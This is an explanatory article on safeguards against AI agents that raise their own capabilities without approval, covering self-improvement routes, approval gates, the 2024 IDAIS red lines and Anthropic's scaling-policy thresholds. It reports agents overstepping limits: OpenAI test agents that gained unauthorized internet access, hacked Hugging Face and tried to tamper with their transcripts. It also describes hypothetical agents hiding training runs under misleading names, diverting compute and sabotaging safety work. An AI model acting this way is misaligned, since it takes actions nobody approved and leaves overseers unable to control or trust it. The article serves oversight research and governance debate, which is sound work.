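# Safeguards against AI agents improving their own capabilities without authorization

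## What counts as unauthorized self-improvement

Unauthorized self-improvement means that an AI agent raises its own capability, or that of a successor model, in a way no responsible person approved. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools and takes many steps toward a goal. Approval is the hard part to define, because AI companies now give agents this kind of work on purpose. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them and do a growing share of the research. Barring agents from all work on AI would halt much of a company's business, so the company has to separate approved work from unapproved work, and the two can look identical.

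The idea of self-improving AI is much older than AI agents. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), an article by the statistician I. J. Good, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good was in favor of building such a machine, and opened the article by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. But Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how people could keep it under control.

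The term "recursive self-improvement", for AI that builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI, came later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing it in the 2000s. Leading companies still use the term differently, the business newspaper Mint reported in September 2026. Some apply it whenever AI helps develop AI, and others only when the process runs without people.

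### A coding agent with cluster credentials

Suppose an AI company uses a coding agent built on a model. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it has learned. Training adjusts those numbers so that the model's outputs score better on examples or tasks. This takes a lot of compute, or processing power. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, cites a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Fine-tuning is a shorter and cheaper round of training on a model that already exists. The agent has a login to the company's cluster, the linked machines that run these jobs, because its duties include launching tests there.

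Weights do nothing until software feeds them inputs and acts on their outputs. That software is the scaffold. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time $t$ as a pair:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

On their definition, self-improvement is a lasting change that the agent's own activity causes in its weights $\theta$ or its scaffold $\Sigma$, which consists of prompts $p$, memory $m$, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and control logic $g$. The definition excludes whatever the agent holds in working memory during a single job. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction with its own example of a coding agent. A reminder to run the tests before submitting one patch is a temporary adjustment, but the agent changes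 itself if it saves such an instruction in its standing prompt.

### Three routes and the access each one needs

The coding agent could train a successor. It would need training code, data, a place to save the result, permission to run large jobs on the cluster, and, unless it trains from scratch, read access to existing weights. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, so one would be hard to hide. The agent could also influence a successor in less visible ways. In one variant that Pu and colleagues describe, it rewrites only the prompt that selects training examples. This changes how later versions learn, but the agent needs only permission to edit a few lines of text and never touches a weight file. In a further variant, the agent rewrites the procedure that produces such selection rules, so the edit is one step further from any behavior a reviewer might notice.

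An agent can also gain capability by acquiring compute, without any change to its weights or scaffold. With more compute, the same agent can run in more copies, work for longer, or try bigger experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that once models can do expert-level AI research at running costs comparable to today's, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The access needed to acquire compute is ordinary, such as a cloud account with a payment card attached or a credential with a generous quota, which the coding agent already has.

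Finally, the agent could alter itself by changing its weights or its scaffold. To change its weights, it needs compute to find better ones and write access to the copy the company runs. Ren and colleagues describe weight changes as slow and costly but stable, with effects across many tasks. Scaffold changes are faster and easier to reverse. They also require far less access, because prompts, memory and tools are text and code that may well be in the same repository the agent regularly edits. The control logic $g$ can include safety constraints, so an agent with permission to improve its scaffold may also have permission to edit those constraints.

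### The same run, approved or not

Suppose the coding agent starts a fine-tuning run. If an engineer requested exactly this run the day before, with a named dataset and a limit on the number of chips, the agent is doing its job. The command, the credential and the entry in the cluster's log would be the same if nobody had requested it. The run is a violation if nobody with the authority to approve it did so, and the log may not show whether anyone did.

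An agent's credentials may let it do things that no one has approved. An engineer who approves one run has not approved a second run with ten times the compute. Approval from another agent has a responsible person behind it only if someone delegated that decision and is accountable for it.

How the agent came to launch the run also matters. In the simplest case, an engineer tells the agent to raise the next model's score on a coding test. This is assigned work, and the remaining questions are whether the agent stays within the assignment and whether anyone checks the result.

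The engineer might instead ask the agent to repair a slow data pipeline. After several failed attempts, the agent fine-tunes a copy of itself on the pipeline's code, because a stronger model would finish the repair sooner. Nobody requested or prohibited the fine-tuning. An agent can do this without any drive for power, because extra capability helps with almost any task. A clear rule, or a login that cannot start training jobs, might be enough to prevent it.

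The serious case is an agent that launches a training job despite instructions forbidding it, perhaps under a misleading name. The written rule has already failed, so the company needs barriers that hold even when an agent tries to get around them. Chan and colleagues point to an incident from security testing in which roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cyber evaluations in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorized internet access, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and attempted to tamper with their own transcripts. None of this was self-improvement, but an agent could use the same methods to reach compute or hide a training run.

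### The worry, and the case for slower progress

Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, fear that AI capabilities could grow too fast for anyone to oversee. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to catch problems and lose the expertise to recognize them. A misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend, could then "poison" the successors it helps to build. Mint reported that OpenAI said in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

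Pu and colleagues describe a small experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a self-improving system passed a flaw on to later versions of itself. In the system, one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own rewriting procedure. Some of the test tasks used self-signed security certificates, and the rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks they had not seen before. Troublingly, they did so even after further rounds on a clean set of tests. Roesner and Kohno contaminated the original tests deliberately, so the result is weak evidence of how often such flaws arise by accident.

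The main doubt concerns Good's "unquestionably". Cunningham and colleagues point out that a machine able to design better machines need not set off an explosion, because ideas get harder to find and other inputs run short. Their baseline model tracks algorithmic efficiency $A$ (how little training compute a given level of ability requires), its rate of improvement $\dot{A}$, and AI capabilities $C$. An elasticity $\varepsilon$ is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. With human labor and compute held fixed, progress accelerates by itself only if

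$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term captures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. The product represents the loop Good had in mind, in which better algorithms make more capable models, which find better algorithms. If the sum stays below one, growth fades. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of model ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the sum to reach one. They put the actual figure at roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, and they see signs that it is rising.

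Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research effort, $r$. Progress accelerates when $r$ exceeds 1, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. At those levels the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half, provided no other bottleneck appeared. The 9% figure is compatible with these estimates because it describes today's partial automation, while $r$ describes what would follow full automation. It is still unclear whether another bottleneck would appear first. Experiments may need ever more compute as models grow, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

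The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (July 2026) offers more support for the skeptics. It reports that models get worse when they train on their own output without any outside signal, and that current systems fall short on research taste, the ability to choose problems worth working on. The second finding looks less secure than the first, because Chan and colleagues cite work in which models, in some situations, predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. The survey also acknowledges that none of the skeptical results limits what AI can achieve when people direct its self-improvement.

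Researchers disagree about whether AI will automate AI research and whether explosive growth would follow. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers attributed this difference to their closer view of rapid progress, while skeptics said companies have reason to exaggerate to please investors. The proportions deserve little weight because 182 people were invited and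 ten of the 25 participants came through personal networks and referrals. The interviews also predate the advances of 2026.

Much of this dispute is about speed, but unauthorized self-improvement can be a problem for a company at any speed. One unapproved fine-tuning run that makes an agent better at avoiding detection does harm even if no intelligence explosion follows.

### Four kinds of safeguard

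Companies can set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stated protections. The coding agent's employer might test whether the agent can do a junior researcher's work and, if so, tighten its permissions. Field and colleagues found their interviewees divided over such fixed "red lines". One former company researcher called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A vague threshold is hard to measure, but a precise one grows less connected to the danger it stands for.

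Access limits work regardless of the agent's abilities or motives. A company can deny the agent's account permission to train models, or store the weights where the agent cannot modify them.

RAND's 2024 report provides a common scale of five security levels for protecting weights, each defined by the attackers a system can probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops most opportunistic professionals. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 holds against most standard operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 could plausibly hold against most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Level 3 requires two independent layers of security, and level 5 requires eight, which RAND judged impossible to achieve at the time. An agent with valid credentials resembles an insider, so level 3 is the lowest level relevant to it. However, RAND studied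 the theft of weights and not tampering, and an agent that alters its own weights needs to write to them but doesn't need to steal them. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapted the scale to research knowledge, which can leak through a brief conversation.

Monitoring can catch what access limits miss, but whoever is watching must also be able to stop the job. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop options for pausing specific AI research workloads. They also note that recent models have become harder to oversee, and a monitor that relies on transcripts is weak against agents that try to alter them.

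Human approval is the most direct form of authorization, because a named person agrees to the run before it starts. It works only if that person has the time and understanding to judge the request. An engineer who gets hundreds of requests a day from agents may approve them unread, which leaves the company with very little oversight even though every run has a signature. Even so, a group of scientists who called for a limit on AI self-improvement in 2024 chose explicit approval as the condition for allowing it.

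## The 2024 call for human approval and four proposed safeguards

Scientists issued the call for human approval in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five "red lines" for AI development. Under the first, an AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself" unless it has "explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so it applies to training a successor. Acquiring compute fits better under a separate line against actions that unduly increase a system's power. The other three lines concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and systems that mislead their designers or regulators about whether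 they could cross the other lines.

The web page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, from the research organization FAR.AI, lists 25 Beijing signatories. They include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao; the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield; Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI; and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. None is listed as affiliated with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

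The statement has no legal force, and the signatories did not define "approval", "assistance" or "improve". They did not specify who may approve, what that person has to know, or whether one approval can cover a year of training runs. Read literally, "improve" includes an agent saving a reminder in its own standing prompt. Assistance is a more demanding condition than approval because it implies that people do part of the work, but Field and colleagues omit it when they quote the rule. They also omit the words "be able to", under which an agent breaks the rule if its credentials would let it start an unapproved run, even if it never does.

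### Two ways things could go wrong

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the red line into practical measures in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. The paper came out of a two-day workshop of 20 people run by the Safe AI Forum, which also organizes the IDAIS meetings.

They expect competition to push companies into handing most software research to agents. With fewer people watching, a misaligned agent could sabotage safety work by planting dangerous goals in synthetic training data, falsifying a safety experiment, or staying silent about bad behavior in a model it is supposed to grade. In what they call an unauthorized internal deployment, it could also divert compute meant for experiments to its own projects, such as research on evading its monitors.

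The other danger is that if agents improve AI very quickly, dangerous abilities could appear inside a company before any government hears of them. A model that was stolen, or that copied itself outside the company, could also keep improving afterward. Clymer and colleagues are "highly uncertain" that such rapid improvement will happen at all.

They set two deadlines. Two of their safeguards should be in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. A company reaches that point when giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. These figures don't measure how much productivity the companies would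 lose without agents, so they don't prove that any company has crossed the threshold, but they do suggest that it isn't remote.

The other two safeguards are due before agents can bring AI to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. Catastrophic capabilities are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds "communication tools" because, unlike the thresholds in company policies, they don't trigger any action. They warn that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

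### What a developer would have to build

The first recommendation is that developers thoroughly understand, rather than merely know, the safety-critical details of how they train, test and assure their systems. A company would need tools to inspect training data, and reviewers who check experimental code for signs of sabotage. Under this recommendation, developers also should not let AI systems judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

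The next safeguard is detecting agents that "egregiously" misuse compute, for instance through unauthorized training runs. Clymer and colleagues list monitoring, compute limits on experiments, internal security, and a plan for cutting off or shutting down a suspect agent, but they leave the design open. A workable version would probably start with a register of approved runs, each with a responsible person, a dataset and a compute limit. The cluster would refuse any training job without an entry, and a separate meter would compare actual use with the register. If the register allowed 512 chips for 24 hours, or 12,288 chip-hours, and the meter showed 15,000, someone would have to explain the extra 2,712.

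Such a meter has to run where agents cannot alter it. Clymer and colleagues cite the precedent of Stuxnet, malware that hid its code from the Iranian scientists whose equipment it attacked. An agent could also stay within its allowance but train something other than what was approved, which usage totals would not reveal, so the system would have to check that the code and data match what the approver saw. A small fine-tuning run is even harder to detect because it might blend in with a busy cluster's normal activity, and it may not count as egregious.

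The remaining safeguards address speed. Developers should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. This requires continuous testing of internal models, a reporting channel, and a government able to act on the reports, perhaps with new legal powers. When Clymer and colleagues wrote their paper, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external release.

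Finally, developers should secure their critical software against theft by outsiders, insiders and the AI systems themselves. Defending against the most capable attackers requires roughly the highest of RAND's five security levels, which Clymer and colleagues expect will take years to reach.

None of the four safeguards is an approval procedure. Clymer and colleagues observe that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear", and their recommendations mostly do not clarify them. Understanding is a precondition for approval, and detection catches runs that were never approved, but neither settles how a person should handle a request for approval.

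### What the approver has to understand

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. To oversee the coding agent's fine-tuning request in this sense, an approver would need to know what data will be used, what the new model will probably be able to do, who will use it, whether the planned tests could reveal a hidden flaw, and how to undo the result. If all of this information comes from the agent's own summary, the approver is relying on the agent they are supposed to check.

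Bodkin and colleagues, who include the Beijing signatory Hadfield, conclude that approval without comprehension is "meaningless". To test comprehension, they propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI help. The team must show that it deeply understands the design, the process and how the code behaves, and that it knows the findings well, though no single person needs to know everything. If the team fails, work on that piece stops until the team fixes the problem, and repeated failures suspend the unit's right to release.

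Auditing only a sample takes less work, and the threat of an audit may itself make people read more carefully. However, the standard is lenient about explaining a model's behavior. Contributors need not explain its root causes beyond what the industry generally understands. This is realistic, because nobody can fully explain those causes, but it means a team could pass the audit and still have no idea whether its new model is misaligned.

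Comprehension may also be getting harder to maintain. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average.

### More requests than reviewers

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much text human reviewers would face. Ten thousand agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, would write roughly $10^{12}$ tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would read about $10^8$ words a day, roughly 10,000 times less. Reviewers don't need to read every token to judge a training run, but they could still examine only a small fraction of the work closely.

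Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most prompts are harmless, so this figure alone proves little. But in a controlled study, a research vendor slipped one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% caught it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

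The 13.6% may not carry over to an engineer guarding a real cluster, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic published the numbers to justify replacing the prompts with the classifier. The decline over a session is more informative, and so is the same article's finding that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. People seem to scrutinize requests that are few and substantial, which suggests asking for approval once per training run rather than once per command.

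Even a careful reviewer struggles with large numbers. Suppose a reviewer wrongly passes one harmful request in 1,000, and 2,000 harmful requests arrive over time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

or about 86%. By coincidence, that is also the chance that one of Anthropic's testers would miss a single dangerous command. To bring the risk over 2,000 harmful requests down to 1%, the reviewer could make only about one error in 200,000.

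Adding a second reviewer with the same error rate would lower the overall risk to about 0.2% if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, because both would fail on the same request only one time in a million. But two tired engineers who read the same misleading summary will tend to make the same mistake, and so will two copies of one model. An agent that can reword and resubmit a rejected request can also search for whatever the reviewers overlook.

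### A mathematical limit on approval gates

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers what happens if the requests never stop. A gate accepts or rejects each change that a system proposes to its own weights. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts proposal number $n$ if it is harmful, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens wants both

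$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty$$

The first condition keeps the total expected number of wrong approvals finite, even if every proposal is harmful. The second requires approved improvements to continue without end, which rules out a gate that stays safe by refusing everything. A constant error rate of one in 1,000 fails the first condition, because the sum of the error rates grows without limit. The gate must therefore grow stricter over time. Error rates of $1/n^2$ would meet the first condition, because they add up to about 1.64.

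But a stricter gate also turns away more good changes. If safe and harmful proposals look partly alike, a standard inequality gives

$$\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on how different the two kinds of proposal look. In one of Scrivens's cases $\beta$ is $2/3$. With $\delta_n = 1/n^2$, the acceptance rate for good changes then shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of $n^{-4/3}$, and those terms have a finite sum too. The gate approves a limited number of improvements and then, in effect, closes.

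The limit also matters over finite timescales. In the same case, with error rates summing to at most 1, the best possible gate would accept about 9 of 100 good proposals, 33 of 10,000, and only 87 of a million.

How far this result applies to a real laboratory depends on its assumptions. The proof requires that safe and harmful changes overlap in the features the gate examines, which seems realistic because an approved and an unapproved run can look identical in the log. It also requires error rates that fall at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1. Scrivens concedes that the impossibility result need not hold if the rates fall more slowly, for example as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, though the finite ceiling remains.

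Other assumptions fit less well. The main proof assumes that the mix of proposals is stable over time, but agents and their methods keep changing. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reviews a robotics system in which a saved automatic checker was wrong on 91% of the later attempts it passed. Such drift is a problem for a real gate, but the theorem describes a different problem. The theorem also assumes continuous changes to numerical weights, whereas scaffold edits are changes to text, and a person who approves a training run decides before the new weights exist.

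The error sum is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes a harmful proposal arrives at every step. If harmful proposals became rare quickly enough, the expected number of wrong approvals could stay finite even with a constant error rate. The theorem leaves out this benefit of better-aligned agents, which would give the gate fewer harmful proposals to catch.

Laboratories also have options besides approving or rejecting a change outright. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own scaffold. The system holds any self-modification with a suspiciously large gain for review, and it can roll back every generation. Rollback makes a wrong approval less harmful, provided someone notices in time and no copy of the agent has left the laboratory. Harmful changes with modest gains would still not trigger review.

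Scrivens proposes replacing judgment with proof. The method starts from a model known to be safe, calculates how far its weights can move before it could become unsafe, and accepts only changes within that distance. If the calculation is right, the gate never accepts a harmful change. Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. All 50 sampled changes within the distance were safe, and the gate accepted an estimated 35% of proposals.

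In that test, "safe" meant only that the model's error at predicting text stayed below a set limit. Nobody has a comparable formula for "will not sabotage its successor". All accepted versions also stay close to the original model, so a system could make endless approved changes without improving much, unless someone verifies a new starting point. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) derives a related restriction from learning theory: a self-modifying agent keeps its guarantee of learning reliably from data only if there is a fixed cap on the complexity of the models it can become.

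The theorem is a good argument against relying on a single filter forever, but it doesn't show that human approval is useless for the next hundred training runs. Scrivens accepts that an ordinary gate may be adequate for that long.

### Would the rule forbid normal research?

A ban on self-improvement might seem to prohibit routine AI research. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues said that even a compiler optimization involves some intelligence. Another worried that drawing red lines too early would hinder beneficial development. FAR.AI's announcement was open to this objection because it described the scientists as advocating a ban on developing systems that can autonomously improve.

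The statement calls for human approval of this work, not a ban on it. An engineer who requests a fine-tuning run and lets an agent carry it out breaks no rule. The practical burden depends on how much work each approval covers. A standing approval for a class of small experiments, with a fixed dataset and compute limit, would let most research proceed without delay.

However, standing approvals tend to widen. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A laboratory that similarly approved "all training experiments" would formally comply with a requirement for human approval but have no control over what its agents did.

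The "assistance" condition is harder to reconcile with the companies' plans. Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that the field should aim for systems that do research together with people, from the first idea to the experiment. Such research would meet both of the Beijing conditions. A fully automated researcher, which OpenAI hopes to have by 2028, could fail the assistance condition even if a person approved every run.

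## Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, six months before the Beijing meeting. The RSP included a rule about autonomous AI and was the first frontier safety policy, meaning a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic's board can change it. Anthropic had revised it eight times by July 2026, and five of those revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research. The thresholds are based on what a model can do and don't address whether a person approved a particular training run. They are meant to get stronger protections in place before agents can do serious damage with an unapproved training run.

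### From self-copying to research

The 2023 threshold concerned what Anthropic called "autonomous replication and adaption". Anthropic worried about a model that could earn money and use it to keep copies of itself running, in operations that people would struggle to shut down. Such a model would have needed protections at ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are graded sets of security and deployment measures. By October 2024 Anthropic had decided that the abilities it was testing for did not justify ASL-3, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Version 2.0 turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically require safeguards. In the 2025 versions, a model reaches the checkpoint if it can do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two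 to eight hours.

Version 2.0 also added a threshold for systems that can "significantly advance AI development". Anthropic feared that such systems could bring advances faster than it could evaluate them. The new version retained the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This threshold is more relevant to unauthorized self-improvement than the one from 2023, because an agent that trains a better successor on the company's cluster doesn't have to escape or earn money.

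### AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the AI research threshold in two. A model reached the first, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. AI R&D-4 required the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects model weights against theft by non-state attackers, and a written argument about misalignment that Anthropic calls an affirmative case. The second, AI R&D-5, was "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". AI R&D-5 required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which protects them against theft by states, and Anthropic expected to require an affirmative case as well.

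The arithmetic behind "dramatic" is in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic estimated how fast the effective training compute of the world's best model grew between 2018 and 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra processing power. Raw compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run a further factor of 3:

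$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35 \text{ per year}, \qquad 35^2 \approx 1{,}200$$

A model would reach AI R&D-5 if two years of such growth happened, or looked likely to happen, in a single year. Anthropic rounded the resulting factor to 1,000. The 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring it magnifies any error. If the estimate were 2 instead, the threshold would be about 550.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If the company couldn't, it would act as though the model had reached the threshold.

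### What an affirmative case has to show

Under AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks "from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. This is a higher bar than ordinary safety testing, in which a model passes if the testers find nothing alarming. The evidence would cover the model's abilities, its alignment, and mitigations such as monitoring. For a coding agent with cluster credentials, Anthropic might argue that the agent cannot hide a training run, that it shows no tendency to try, or that someone would stop the job before it did harm. Several such arguments make a stronger case than one, provided they don't all depend on the same tests.

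Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a full argument of this kind with eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities to do harm without anyone noticing), and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow. The report includes Claude's own review of the assessment, but this is weak evidence about Claude's honesty. Anthropic warns in its policy that highly capable AI systems could manipulate the evidence in such assessments.

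### Why a speed threshold calls for guarding the weights

If a model doubles the pace of research at Anthropic, a thief who copies its weights and has enough compute could use it to speed up a rival program, without Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that faster AI research could quickly bring about all the other dangers the policy covers, including help with novel biological weapons. Stolen weights would therefore be worth more than the model's current abilities suggest, because the thief could use them to build better models.

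Security against weight theft may do little to stop the agent itself. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger at the AI R&D-4 threshold is mostly sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which doesn't depend on stolen weights. But the change relaxed the standard for insiders, and an agent with credentials resembles an insider more than any other kind of attacker.

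Some of the ASL-3 measures would still hinder an agent trying to change its own weights, but they would do much less to stop it from editing its scaffold. Anthropic (2026) keeps a non-binding list of plans from October 2024 on its policy updates page. The company planned to require more than one person's authorization for access to weights, grant that access only temporarily, and give researchers tools that don't access the weights directly. It also planned decoy weight files that would expose anyone who opened them.

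### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed AI R&D-4. It kept the affirmative case in a looser form, as a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" that heavily used AI systems will not commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. It replaced AI R&D-5 with a threshold for a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

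The main change was to separate what Anthropic recommends to the whole industry from what it plans to do regardless of its competitors. At the automated research threshold, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument on three points:

- Nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. This probably requires about level 4 on RAND's scale.
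- The same holds for malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive.
- The models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own.

Anthropic's own plan is less demanding. It includes ambitious research on security, systematic alignment assessments, and better attempts to break its own safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports that Anthropic's commitment at this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap. Anthropic calls these goals public targets, not hard commitments.

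Anthropic wants to have "eyes on everything" by keeping central logs of all critical AI development and having AI systems search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. This goal is especially relevant to unauthorized self-improvement, but the logs would expose unapproved training runs only if Anthropic also kept a register of approved ones.

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They cover public models and the riskier internal ones, including any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance, must also approve a report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already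 dangerous.

Anthropic must obtain external review of a report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from it that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly complete version, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review.

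The commitment to stop if safeguards were inadequate became much narrower. Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show that it has contained the risks, and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections. Neither promise applies if, for example, three companies reach the threshold within a few months of each other and one of them has poor safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

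A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 made this exception the standard policy.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic (2026) added, when announcing the rewrite, that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was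 high. The company also cited slow government action and said that one company might be unable to build some safeguards alone, pointing to RAND's judgment that level 5 security was not currently possible.

The RAND point is weaker for automated research than it looks, because Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 at that threshold, not level 5. The competition argument is stronger, although every company in a race could make it.

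Critics had accused Anthropic of dropping promises before. In 2023 it committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article on the news site Obsolete, reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic had disclosed the change two months before the release in the changelog for version 2.1 of the policy, but the summary of that version on its updates page omits it.

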